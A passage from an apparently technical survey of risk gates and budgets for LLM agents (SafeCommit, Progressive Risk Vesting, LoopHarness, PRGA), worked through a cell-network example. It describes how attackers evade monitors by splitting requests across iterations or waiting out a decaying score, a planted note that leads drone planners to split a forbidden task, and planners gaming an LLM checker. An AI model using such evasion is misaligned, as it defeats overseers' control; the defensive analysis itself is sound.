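In the proof, α limits unsafe commits as a share of all cases, including those in which the gate refuses to commit. If a gate with α = 1% approves one plan in five, up to 5% of the plans it approves could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. At that approval rate, an operator who wants at most 1% of approved plans to be unsafe would have to set α at 0.2%. Even then, the 1% would be an average over easy and hard evenings, whereas the cost calculation needs the risk of the plan under consideration.

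The same issue affects gates that use a single risk score. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, train a model to score the risk of each tap or swipe by a phone agent, and use conformal risk control to decide which scores are low enough. Among n labelled past actions, they count the harmful ones that a threshold would let through. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

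With 999 past actions and α = 0.01, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. Feng and colleagues' formula then limits harmful executed actions to an average of 1% of all proposed actions, although they describe this setting as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the phone executes half of what the agent proposes, 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

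### What the SafeCommit simulation found

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator. Each episode had three to six possible states, three possible actions, and probes that always returned correct results. They used 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 others for testing in each of ten repetitions. The target α was 0.05, and the full gate could run up to two probes.

| Method | Unsafe commits | Tasks completed | Fallbacks |
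|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the single likeliest state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Run one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Acting on the most likely state did badly because the simulator often produced strong evidence for false states. A single random probe prevented most of the unsafe commits, so much of the improvement over 41.2% comes from doing any check at all. SafeCommit's choice of probe and stricter approval rule then roughly halved the unsafe commits that remained.

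Without probes, the gate ended 52.8% of episodes in a fallback. For each possible action in those episodes, the evidence left open at least one state that ruled the action out, and the gate had no way to exclude that state. Allowing one probe cut fallbacks to 2.4% and raised task completion to 95.1%. A gate that cannot get more evidence may therefore look safe to an operator mainly because it refuses so often. Without probes, unsafe commits made up 2.5% of all episodes but about 5.3% of the 47.2% in which the gate committed, slightly above the 5% target.

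The test used a simulator, with no deployed agent. The simulator supplied the list of possible states, their scores and a perfect safety map, and in the main experiment the true state was always on the list. Akewar and Ranjan present the results as a check that the mechanism works. An LLM that has to list the possible states from a messy log may do much worse, and nobody has yet measured β for one.

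### Two other ways to choose the threshold

An operator can also try several thresholds on test cases and keep the best one that meets a risk limit. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* does this in a simple grid world, where an LLM turns an instruction into a goal and a gate decides whether the instruction was clear enough to act on. Some instructions are normal, and others are ambiguous, contradictory, invalid or empty. From a fixed list of gates, the study keeps those for which the upper confidence limit on the wrong-commit rate for unclear instructions is below 5%. Of these, it picks the one that accepts the most normal instructions.

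The confidence limit allows for luck in a small sample. If a gate makes no wrong commits in 59 independent cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its true rate of wrong commits is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs 299 independent cases with no wrong commits. Trying many gates increases the chance that a poor one passes by luck, so the chosen gate should be tested again on new cases.

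Of three local models, Gemma and Qwen stayed below 5% in the fresh test but Llama did not, so passing on the calibration set was not sufficient even in a small artificial world. The study also included an LLM controller that decided every step as it went, with no separate rule for abstaining. The controller used orders of magnitude more tokens and was no better at deciding when to commit.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, estimate a separate risk for each decision. Three LLMs debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system summarises the debate in two numbers, which are the average probability that the models give to their top answer and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the past debates with the most similar numbers and calculates a cautious estimate of the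 chance that the answer is right:

L = (share of similar cases that were right) − (allowance for imperfect similarity) − √(ln(400) / 2k)

Here k is the number of similar cases, and the 400 follows from the study's settings. The last term shrinks as k grows. The system acts as soon as L reaches 1 − α and defers to a person if L never does. The probability of acting wrongly is then at most δ + α + ε, where δ covers bad luck in the calibration data and ε covers information the two-number summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues stress that this bound holds only if the allowance for similarity and ε are large enough. Their diagnostics can call that into question but can't prove it.

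On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, the system acted on 84% of questions and was right on 96% of those. On LogiQA, it acted on 28% and was right on 89% of those. On MuSR, which had only 756 questions and a high error rate, it acted in two of ten random splits of the data. Deferring is sensible when a gate has few relevant cases.

Wang and colleagues also emphasise that the system made only 9–12% of the errors it was permitted on four benchmarks. But the error budgets were so generous that a gate accepting every final answer would have stayed within them on all six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the debates ended in a wrong answer about 5% of the time, while the budget allowed 22%. When the researchers tuned simple confidence thresholds to act as often as the system did, accuracy differed from the system's by at most 1.6 percentage points. The advantage they claim is that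 an operator can derive the threshold from a declared budget before deployment, without searching for one on each task.

This design would struggle with the 1% limit for cell B. The largest group of similar cases in the study was 512, which makes the last term about 0.077. Even if all 512 answers had been right, L could not exceed 92%. Reaching 99% with this formula would take almost 30,000 similar cases without an error. An exact binomial limit at the same confidence level would take about 600, so much of the difficulty comes from the formula. For the cells, the simplest approach is to collect several hundred nights of load records and test a plain threshold on them. SafeCommit's list of states would still be useful for hazards that rarely appear in those records, such as a stuck meter.

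### Signs of a bad threshold

Unsafe commits are the most obvious sign of a problem, but the fix depends on how each one happened. Akewar and Ranjan distinguish four kinds of failure, and a builder can tell them apart if the gate logs its states and scores.

| What the log shows | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The true state was never on the list | The way the gate proposes states |
| The threshold removed the true state | The calibration, if this happens more often than α allows |
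| The true state was on the final list, but the safety map marked the action as safe | The safety map |
| The gate kept the right states and fell back because its probes didn't settle the question | The choice of probes |

The fallback rate alone can be misleading. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the list in 10.1% of episodes, unsafe commits rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, and fallbacks stayed at zero. The remaining states could all lead to the same wrong action.

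To find needless fallbacks, the operator has to know what would have happened if the gate had approved the plan. The load records make this fairly easy for the cells. If the gate refused to let A sleep and the cells' combined load never passed 92 that night, B could have carried it all. One such night doesn't prove the gate was wrong, because a plan with a 2% risk usually ends well, but the gate should still refuse it under a 1% limit. The operator should therefore look at groups of refusals. If the gate estimated a 10% risk for each of 500 refused plans and only one would have caused an overload, its estimates are far too high.

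A good average can also hide a subgroup in which the gate fails. If there are 18 unsafe commits on 900 ordinary nights and 25 on 100 concert nights, the overall rate is 4.3%, which meets a 5% target, but the rate on concert nights is 25%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy. The average estimate was 80%, close to the true 78%, but the estimates were 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of comments to moderate.

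The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough cases in each. A 1% conformal target for concert nights needs at least 99 concert nights. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that the chance of at least one bad threshold grows with the number of groups. If each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance of getting a bad threshold, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Dividing the 5% among the groups keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes every threshold stricter.

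On a shared channel, cases in which the planner has read other agents' messages are one group to test separately. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell to 73.9%, against a target of 90%, when a model's peers all supported the same wrong answer. Replacing the planner can also invalidate a calibration. Even a sound threshold limits the risk of only one commitment, and the radio agents may make dozens in a night.

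## Limiting risk across many commitments and agents

Suppose the gate approves 100 plans in one night, each with a 1% chance of overloading B. If the failures are independent, the chance that no plan overloads B is about 37%, as in Bhardwaj's example of 100 steps. The chance of at least one overload is therefore about 63%, even though each plan was within the 1% limit.

The 1% limit came from comparing a saving of 2 units with a loss of 200 from an overload. If every overload loses the same 200 units, gains and losses add up plan by plan, and the operator needs no separate limit for the whole night. The operator does need one if even one overload is unacceptable, for example because it cuts off emergency calls.

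### A budget that doesn't assume independence

Failures on a shared channel are rarely independent, since one stuck meter can spoil every plan that relies on it. Fortunately, there is a limit that holds however the failures are related. If plan *i* fails with probability p_i, then

P(at least one failure) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

The sum on the right is the average number of failures per night. Each night with a failure adds at least one to the total, so the share of such nights can't exceed that average. To keep the total risk of 100 plans at or below 5%, the operator can limit each plan's risk to 5%/100 = 0.05%.

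If the failures are independent, 100 plans at 0.05% each have a total risk of 4.9%, so the formula overestimates the risk only slightly. If all the plans fail together or not at all, the total risk is only 0.05%, and the gate has refused a lot of acceptable work.

A limit this low is also hard to verify. The operator needs about 6,000 cases without a failure, compared with 299 for a 1% limit. At one load record per night, collecting them would take 16 years.

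The shares can be unequal. One plan at 1% and 80 plans at 0.05% also add up to 5%, so the gate can keep a running total and give larger shares to the plans that matter most.

### Three layers of assurance for one plan

A single plan can also fail in several ways. Bensalem and colleagues divide responsibility for the plan's safety among three layers, each with its own contract. Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes.

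| Layer | When it decides | Care robot | Cell network |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before observing the world | The plan visits only authorised rooms and keeps cameras off in bathrooms | The agent has permission to put A to sleep and move its load |
| Operational | After observing current conditions | Room 15 is closed, and a dim corridor requires a speed limit | A fresh reading shows enough room on B |
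| Functional | Continuously during execution | The robot stops for a resident and limits the force of its arm | A controller wakes A before B passes 95 |

Let U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability gives

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

Here P(O | U) is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee holds. The formula is exact and doesn't assume independence.

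For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857, so about one run in seven would be unsafe. If failing sensors reduce the operational factor to 0.783, the product falls to 0.71, and raising the other two factors to 0.99 brings it only to 0.77. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so a builder can't make up for a weak layer by strengthening the others.

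Some of their other figures need correcting. A second formula, also presented as exact, gives 0.826 for the same robot. The results differ because the values used in the chain rule imply that the user and operational guarantees fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the second calculation assumes 2%. They also give 0.830 as a lower bound, even though it is higher than 0.826. Its formula actually gives an upper bound, because it leaves out a correction for runs in which all three guarantees fail, so it should not be used to certify a system.

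The chain rule covers one run of one agent. If each run has a 0.857 probability of being safe, the chance that ten independent runs are all safe is about 21%, so the operator still needs a limit on total risk across runs.

### Does a safe design need all three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues argue for three separately certified stages, based on when information becomes available. They say the gate should settle authorisation before the agent observes anything, because an unauthorised action may be impossible to undo. The gate can't judge how a plan is carried out until execution begins. They conclude that a design with fewer than three such stages either leaves something unchecked or hides all three inside one component.

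The argument rules out a gate that approves a plan without reading B's load and never checks again. But it can't rule out a single program that checks permission, reads the load and keeps monitoring the meter, because that program counts as three hidden layers. Bensalem and colleagues object that hidden stages are harder to audit and that nobody can estimate their failure rates separately. This is a good reason to separate the stages, but it doesn't show that the single program is unsafe.

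A two-stage design also seems to work, in which the gate holds the plan, reads B's load, checks it together with permission, and then monitors the execution. Holding the plan until the check is complete answers the objection by Bensalem and colleagues that a joint check comes too late because an unauthorised plan may already have started executing. A separate permission check is necessary only when observing itself needs permission, as when a robot has to enter a room to see whether anyone is asleep.

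They also dismiss worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use, but that depends on the case. The formal proof for cell B, for example, allowed for the worst case, and the plan still passed.

Bensalem and colleagues are open about what is missing from their own proposal:

- Nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities reliably. Each step of an LLM agent depends on earlier steps, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. The uncertainty grows as layers are combined, and layers that use the same LLM may fail together.
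- A contract says nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. They would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires a measure of distance between plans, and no suitable one exists for plans written in language.
- The architecture covers a single agent. It certifies nothing about messages from other agents, which may carry false or manipulative content. They suggest a further layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person.

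### A common allowance for agents that create agents

Budgeting is harder when agents create other agents as they work. A planner might start ten helpers to draft ten sleep plans, and some helpers might start helpers of their own. Nobody knows in advance how many will ask to act, so the operator can't divide the 5% budget by a fixed number.

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, in which all agents share one risk allowance. Creating a helper uses none of it, as long as the helper works in a sandbox whose external controls make the specified harm impossible. The gate deducts from the allowance only when an agent receives authority to do something irreversible. With an allowance of 5% for the night, a request would go as follows.

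1. A helper asks to move 20 units from A to B. The gate records the exact action, the helper's identity and the chain of agents that created it.
2. Fixed rules reject the request if it breaks a policy.
3. The gate determines a charge, which is an upper limit on the chance that the action causes harm, given everything known so far.
4. If the charge exceeds the allowance available to that helper, the gate refuses or asks for a narrower request.
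5. Otherwise, it deducts the charge and authorises one execution in a single step, so two requests can't spend the same allowance.

Each retry needs a new charge. If a person approves a refused request, the request must still go back through the gate. An agent may give part of its balance to the agents it creates, but it can't copy any of it. An agent that has a balance of 3% and spends 1% on its own actions can pass on at most 2% in total.

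Wang proves that the chance of any harm during the run is then at most the original allowance. The proof uses the same sum, averaged over everything that might have happened before each request. The bound holds even if failures are dependent, and for any number of agents.

The theorem assumes valid charges, which is a demanding condition. Suppose half of all plans carry no risk and half carry 2%, so the average is 1%. If a parent agent can tell them apart and submits only the risky ones, a gate that charges 1% per plan charges half of what it should. Five approvals use up a 5% allowance, but the actual risks add up to 10%. A conformal threshold controls an average of this kind, so it doesn't supply a valid charge once agents choose which plans to submit. Wang doesn't show how to learn valid charges. The theorem also requires an uncompromised gate and a definition of harm that covers everything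 the operator cares about.

Wang's experiment used random numbers in place of LLM agents. With an allowance of 5% and a charge of 1%, a rule that charges for every candidate allows only five. Charging only for the chosen candidate made it worthwhile to compare 14, which raised the average value of the result by 5.75%.

A separate calculation shows how risk can grow without an allowance. Suppose each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing harm and passes its authority to a random number of others. If that number averages 0.6, the chance that at least one agent in the resulting tree causes harm is 1.2%. The chance rises to 9.7% at an average of 1 and 52% at an average of 1.4. Making each agent 500 times safer would barely change the last figure, because there is a 51% chance that the tree never stops growing. Real trees do stop growing, so these figures illustrate the danger of handing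 out authority freely but don't forecast actual risk.

### Why risk has to carry over between iterations

An allowance works only if it isn't reset during the run. Many agents repeatedly find a task, plan, act and store what they learned. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that common safeguards reset their record of risk at each iteration, while an attacker's progress survives in the agent's memory and task list. If a defence misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who tries once in each of 14 independent iterations has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting through at least once.

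The loss of memory matters even without independence. An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and place each in a different iteration. If a monitor's input is statistically the same in attacked and clean runs, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 90% of such attacks, it would have to stop 90% of clean runs. A more capable model with the same input couldn't do better. The gate needs other evidence, such as a record of where each piece came from or which requests it has already rejected.

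Letting a risk score decay over time is a compromise that an attacker can exploit by waiting. Suppose an incident sets the score to 0.8, each iteration without a new incident multiplies it by 0.7, and the gate blocks sensitive actions while the score is at least 0.5. After one such iteration the score is 0.56 and the gate still blocks these actions. After two it is 0.39, and the attacker can continue.

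In Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, the score stops fading once a fixed rule detects a violation, such as tampering with stored memory. They tested the three approaches on 200 attacks for each waiting time, using simulated tools and one set of models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Quiet iterations | Score reset each time | Score fades | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
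| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

In a broader test with 1,000 attacks of five types, 0.1% succeeded against the full system, compared with 88% to 98% against the alternatives. Agents using the full system completed 96.9% of the matching clean tasks, almost the same share as without any defence. But each attack type targeted a particular component of LoopHarness, and removing that component let almost all attacks of that type through. The test therefore shows that the components work as designed, but it is weaker evidence of protection against unanticipated attacks.

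The results also don't support the simple compounding formula. On a held-out set of attacks, the success rate against an ordinary defence rose from 2.9% after five iterations to 6.2% after ten, and was still 6.2% after 20. If each iteration had carried the same independent risk, the rate would have reached about 11% by then.

LoopHarness also limits the number of unauthorised actions. If it halts after three actions that its rules recognise as unauthorised or suspicious, and at most two actions can run between checks, then at most four recognisably unauthorised actions can occur, however long the loop runs. The limit on unauthorised actions that the rules accept depends on how often a reviewing model notices them. Assuming it catches at least half of the affected iterations, there will be at most four more on average.

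Keeping the score has a serious drawback, because LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing it. In a test of runs after the score is locked, none completed all their tasks. An operator who copies the design needs an authenticated way for a person to clear a false alarm. Otherwise, one faulty meter reading could keep cell A awake indefinitely.

### When every agent keeps to its own limit

Even a complete record of one agent's actions leaves out what the other agents do. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. Each vehicle may transmit up to 500 bytes, and the group may transmit up to 900 in total, to keep its radio signals hard to detect. A planted note leads the LLM planners to divide a forbidden collection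 task among the four vehicles. Each vehicle then transmits 300 bytes, so none of the four local monitors reports a violation, even though the total of 1,200 bytes exceeds the group limit.

The operator could prevent this by lowering each local limit to 225 bytes, since 4 × 225 = 900. The vehicles would then not need a shared counter, but a vehicle with 300 bytes to send would have to stop at 225 even if the other three sent nothing.

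The same mission included another violation that no numerical limit would catch. The four vehicles separately collected coordinates, images, communications data and access routes for a protected site. Each of these was allowed on its own, but the complete set was not. Someone had to write a rule about the combination, and a monitor had to observe all four vehicles to apply it.

A group-wide check also needs messages from every agent. Kekatos and colleagues dropped one message in one test and silenced one vehicle in another. In these tests, an ordinary central monitor missed three violations and reported that all was well. Their own monitor tracked missing messages and returned "unknown" in those cases. Their monitors only report, so a builder has to decide how a gate should handle an "unknown". A cautious gate for cell B would treat a silent agent as having used everything it was allowed.

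### Making delegated budgets add up

Instead of checking the total afterwards, a coordinator can divide it before anyone starts. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, do this with resources such as tokens, the units of text that an LLM processes. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not exceed its own:

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n ≤ B

The same rule applies when those agents delegate further. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the total in reserve and returning unused budget to a common pool.

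One test of this used three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens to share. The budgets added up correctly in all 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. The software receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not shorten the current one. A 15% reserve on the total would have been 15,000 tokens, which is less than the overrun of 16,000. Agents can therefore exceed the total even when their budgets add up correctly, and the reserve has to cover the largest overrun that can happen before the system reacts.

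In a separate test on 70 programming problems, limits on tokens and iterations, together with prompts about the remaining budget, cut average token use by 90%. Agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the limits and 60.0% without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in the solve rate.

Risk budgets need a stricter refund rule. Unused tokens can go back to the pool, and B's spare capacity returns when load leaves the cell. But if the gate refunded the 1% charge after every plan that ended well, an agent could take a 1% risk a hundred times without using up its allowance, and the chance of at least one failure would again be 63%. Wang's gate keeps the charge after any action that could have caused harm, whatever the outcome.

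### What each kind of limit misses and blocks

| Limit | What it misses | Acceptable work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Per action: each plan at most 1% | Risk that builds up over many plans, and harm from several agents together | Few plans at 1%, but many if the operator lowers the limit to 0.05% to protect the whole night |
| Per run: one agent at most 5% a night | Other agents' risks, and earlier risks if a restart clears the record | Low-risk plans late in the night, once earlier plans have used the allowance |
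| Group-wide: all agents together at most 5% a night, and B at most 95 | Agents outside the record, and harmful combinations that nobody wrote a rule for | One agent's plans because another has used the allowance, and possibly everyone's when reports are missing |

A group-wide limit can be split into fixed shares or kept as a common pool. If each of the two radio agents gets 2.5%, each can work without tracking the other, but the energy-saving agent must stop at 2.5% even if the other is idle. A pool lets one agent use what the other leaves unused, but every approval then has to go through one up-to-date record.

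For the cells, the group-wide limit on B's load should come first, because it addresses the overload directly and the gate can check it with simple arithmetic. The 1% limit per plan then covers what this check can't, such as a sudden rise in calls. An allowance for the night is worth adding if one overload would be unacceptable and the operator has enough data to set accurate charges.

The operator also has to decide how often to renew that allowance, because risk adds up across nights just as it does across plans. A 5% allowance renewed every evening permits overloads on an average of about 18 nights a year.

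## Choosing what happens when a plan is not approved

When the night's allowance runs out, the gate refuses plans that it would have approved an hour earlier. Cells A and B still have to carry calls, so a refusal has consequences. Refusing a plan to put A to sleep wastes a little electricity. But suppose A is already asleep, B's load has reached 94 units, and the energy-saving agent proposes to wake A. If the gate refuses because the load reading is 31 seconds old, B may well exceed its limit of 95.

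*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, makes the same point about cars. An AI system that refuses to steer while the car is heading for an obstacle can cause a crash. The contract therefore has to prescribe a response that suits the network's current state. There are six main options, and a gate may use several in turn.

| Response | In the cell network | Safe when | Harmful when |
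|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Read B's meter again and count its phones | Nothing gets worse during the check | B is already filling up |
| Revise and resubmit | Move 5 units instead of 10 | Every revision faces the full set of checks | The planner keeps trying until something slips through |
| Keep the last approved plan | A sleeps until 1:00, as approved, then wakes | The old plan ends safely and its conditions still hold | The old plan has no end, and the morning rush begins |
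| Switch to a verified controller | A simple program wakes A | It takes over early enough | A wakes more slowly than B fills |
| Ask a person | An engineer decides about A | The network can wait for the answer | B is at 94 and the engineer is asleep |
| Reject | A stays awake | The current state is safe | The rejected plan was the one to wake A |

### PRGA's local checks

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation (PRGA), a gate for mobile networks that combines several of these responses. It is designed for requests such as putting a cell to sleep. The October 2026 version of the paper tested PRGA with simulated requests and in a radio emulation, but not with an LLM planner. The May version reports different experiments.

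PRGA first checks what it can without asking anyone else. With the settings for energy saving, it works in this order:

1. It rejects a request that is malformed, has 5 seconds or less left before it expires, or relies on a network snapshot more than 30 seconds old.
2. It rejects a request that has no valid rollback handle, which is a reference to a procedure for undoing the action. Actions listed as irreversible are exempt.
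3. It calculates its own risk score and rejects the request if the score is 0.80 or more. It also rejects a request that would break a known service requirement.
4. It asks for more evidence if the planner's risk score differs from its own by more than 0.15, if the planner requests evidence, if another active request conflicts with this one, or if it can't tell whether a service requirement holds.
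5. It commits the request if the score is at most 0.30, no precondition is outstanding, and the estimated chance of harm is within the budget for that type of action. It treats everything left over as "mid-risk" and asks for evidence.

The score is a weighted sum:

risk = 0.3 × action class + 0.3 × age + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × utilisation

The action class counts as 0.2 for low risk, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Age is the snapshot's age divided by the 30-second limit. Putting a cell to sleep is a medium-risk action. With a 12-second-old snapshot, no conflict and cells that are half full on average, the score is 0.15 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.37, so the gate requests evidence. With a 3-second-old snapshot, the score would be 0.28, low enough to commit if the other conditions hold. Liu and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by hand.

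Waking a cell is a low-risk action. Its score can't exceed 0.76, so the 0.80 limit never blocks it. The freshness check can, because PRGA applies it to every action. If the agent can't get a new snapshot while cell A is asleep, PRGA will reject its request to wake the cell. A builder who copies these rules needs another way to wake it.

### Evidence that has to arrive before approval

If PRGA needs evidence, it first checks whether the evidence can arrive over the available link before the deadline. SafeCommit chooses probes that could rule out dangerous states, whereas PRGA fetches a fixed package that includes votes from other programs, called verifiers. For energy saving, one verifier is responsible for load and another for service agreements.

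| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All verifiers approve | Commit, if no precondition is outstanding and the risk is within budget |
| At least one verifier vetoes | Reject |
| No votes, or some verifiers are undecided and none vetoes | Ask a person |
| The evidence fails to arrive in time | Reject |

If the gate can't fetch evidence, it may still commit a mid-risk request, but only if the action is reversible, the score is at most 0.50, no precondition is outstanding, and the estimated chance of harm is within half the usual budget. This exception doesn't apply to requests held for any of the four reasons in step 4, because those reasons make evidence mandatory.

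Suppose the second agent already has 10 units on the way to B when the first agent asks to put A to sleep. Because the two requests conflict, the first agent's request can be committed only if evidence is fetched and approval is unanimous. If the link is slow, the request is rejected, and if the verifiers don't respond, it goes to a person. A tight deadline doesn't change this, because no rule allows a commit without the evidence.

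A badly written rule can also lead a gate to approve a plan when evidence is missing. For example, if the rule is "approve unless another move is under way" and the record of moves is offline, a program that treats the missing record as "no other move" will approve. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a gate for tool-using agents by distinguishing "false" from "cannot tell". The gate denies a call if it can't evaluate every relevant part of the rule. A reviewer can test for this flaw by disconnecting each data source in turn and checking that no approval depends on the missing data.

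PRGA retrieves evidence selectively, but its gate still fetched evidence for 81% of requests in the final test. Compared with a version that always fetched it and made the same decisions, PRGA reduced the data retrieved by about 7% and the median decision time from 1.81 to 1.53 seconds. A decision took about 3 milliseconds without a fetch and 1.79 seconds with one.

### Risk budgets for different actions

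The harm budgets are 20% for low-risk actions, 10% for medium-risk ones and 5% for high-risk ones. PRGA compares each budget with a cautious estimate, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm in past simulated cases with the same action class and similar scores. If 4 of 100 such cases were harmful, the limit is 8.9%, so a request to put A to sleep is within its 10% budget. If 5 were harmful, the limit is 10.2% and the request fails.

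These budgets are much looser than the 1% in the cell contract. Liu and colleagues chose them so they could tune the gate anywhere from never committing to always committing. An operator should not copy them, because they are not based on the harm an overload would cause. The estimates may also be inaccurate. In a check on separate data, 16 of 100 cases in one group were harmful, above the 13.2% limit, though chance could explain the gap.

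A simpler gate did better than PRGA in the energy-saving simulation. It blocked an action if the current load was too high for the action's risk class, and kept or restored the existing setting. Unsafe actions occurred in 0.97% of decision periods with either gate, but the simpler one scored 3.86 on the energy-saving measure against PRGA's 3.15. The simpler gate also used about a third less data and never handed a decision to a person.

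In a second simulation, of protecting service levels, the two gates with the best service levels hardly ever acted. They handed 15.1% of decisions to a person, and the simulation did not model what that person would do. Neither comparison tested PRGA's check at release or its retry limits, which are the stronger reasons to consider it.

### The check at release

Another agent may change the network while PRGA waits for evidence, so each resource has a version number that increases with every change. Immediately before release, PRGA compares the current number with the one it approved, and rejects the request if they differ or if it can't read the current number. In the radio emulation, the comparison and the action are a single step, so no other change can come between them. The emulated gate refused all 13 valid test requests with an outdated version and carried out all 13 control requests.

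Except in the experiments with limited evidence budgets, PRGA does not recheck the snapshot's age at release, so a snapshot that was 29 seconds old on arrival can be past the 30-second limit when the plan goes out.

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that stops an agent from changing a resource that another agent has reserved. Commands went out during another agent's reservation in 66 of 72 test periods without the guard and in none with it. The guard also lowered the completion rate of ordinary requests by about 8 percentage points. It could not identify a reservation's owner, so it blocked 368 requests from the same source that had made the reservation.

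### Revising a rejected plan

A planner can repair a plan more easily if it knows why the gate rejected it. PRGA returns a receipt showing which conditions failed, whether and when the planner may retry, and which range of values is acceptable, if any. If B is at 90 and the second agent asks to add 10 units, the receipt can show that at most 5 will fit.

Sankar and colleagues compared detailed feedback with a bare refusal on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, using five Qwen models. The agents recovered from 48 blocked actions with feedback and 34 without it. Task success rose for four of the models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the fifth, which was the largest. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

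The gate can also look for a repair itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by an unacceptable value. In 88 of them, a search program found a nearby value that provably satisfied the policy, usually within milliseconds. The search needs a rule for which changes preserve the request's purpose. For example, cutting the first agent's move to 15 units would defeat the purpose because A would stay awake.

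Repairs can also come from a verified plan, which He and colleagues use to guide the agent along an alternative path when Soteria blocks a call.

### When to stop retrying

Without a limit, an agent can keep resubmitting a plan that will never pass. In PRGA, all resubmissions of an original request count toward one limit, three by default, so the gate evaluates the request at most four times. The gate evaluates a resubmission only if something relevant has changed, for example if the agent has supplied a missing field or brought a value into the acceptable range, or if the resource itself has changed. After two resubmissions in a row without such a change, the request goes to a person.

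Liu and colleagues tested this with scripted planners and 720 requests of each type. The table gives the share still unresolved after 24 submissions.

| Strategy | Repairable | Temporarily impossible | Permanently impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGA's limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the receipt, with no retry limit | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Resubmit unchanged | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All the repairable and temporarily impossible requests that were resolved ended in a safe commit. Good feedback was therefore enough for requests that could succeed, and the limits mattered for those that couldn't. The limits also raised the median repair time from 0.50 to 0.70 seconds. A budget of one retry was too tight because it left 6.5% of repairable requests without a safe commit.

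The other important choice is what happens after the last retry. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the gate checks a proposed change and its first revision, and if it flags both, it lets the next proposal through unchecked. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but on the cell network, if a planner proposed an overload three times, the third proposal would be carried out. A gate that protects a hard limit has to end by rejecting the proposal or handing the decision to a person.

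Retries are riskier if an LLM does the checking, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong approval. The planner may also learn what the checker tends to approve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that keeps all earlier objections in the planner's context during retries, and warns that the revisions can end up satisfying the checker instead of doing the task. That system stops after three attempts and returns to the last version known to work.

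### When an immediate retry helps

Waiting after a refusal can also do harm. In Liu and colleagues' radio emulation, a scripted controller had to open enough bandwidth on a cell for data transfers to meet tight deadlines. Another user kept borrowing capacity, which changed the version number, so the gate refused some of the controller's commands as outdated. In one condition the controller waited for its next scheduled decision, while in the other it immediately read the current state, recalculated the bandwidth and sent a new command, with a limit of one resend.

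The immediate resend raised on-time delivery from 77.3% to 89.9% (313 to 364 of 405 transfers). It also raised the number of commands the base station received per block of nine transfers from 55.3 to 58.4, or about 6%. The gate let no outdated command through in either condition.

All the refusals had the same cause, and the script recalculated the command without reading PRGA's receipts. The result therefore supports automatically recalculating the command from current data and resending it after a version mismatch, but it doesn't show how well an LLM would repair a plan that failed for another reason.

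### Keeping the last approved plan

Suppose the gate has approved a plan for A to sleep until 1:00, then wake and take back its 20 units. At 0:50 the agent asks to extend the sleep until 2:00, and the gate rejects the request. The old plan still applies, so A wakes at 1:00. If the old plan had been for A to sleep until further notice, continuing it could overload B in the morning.

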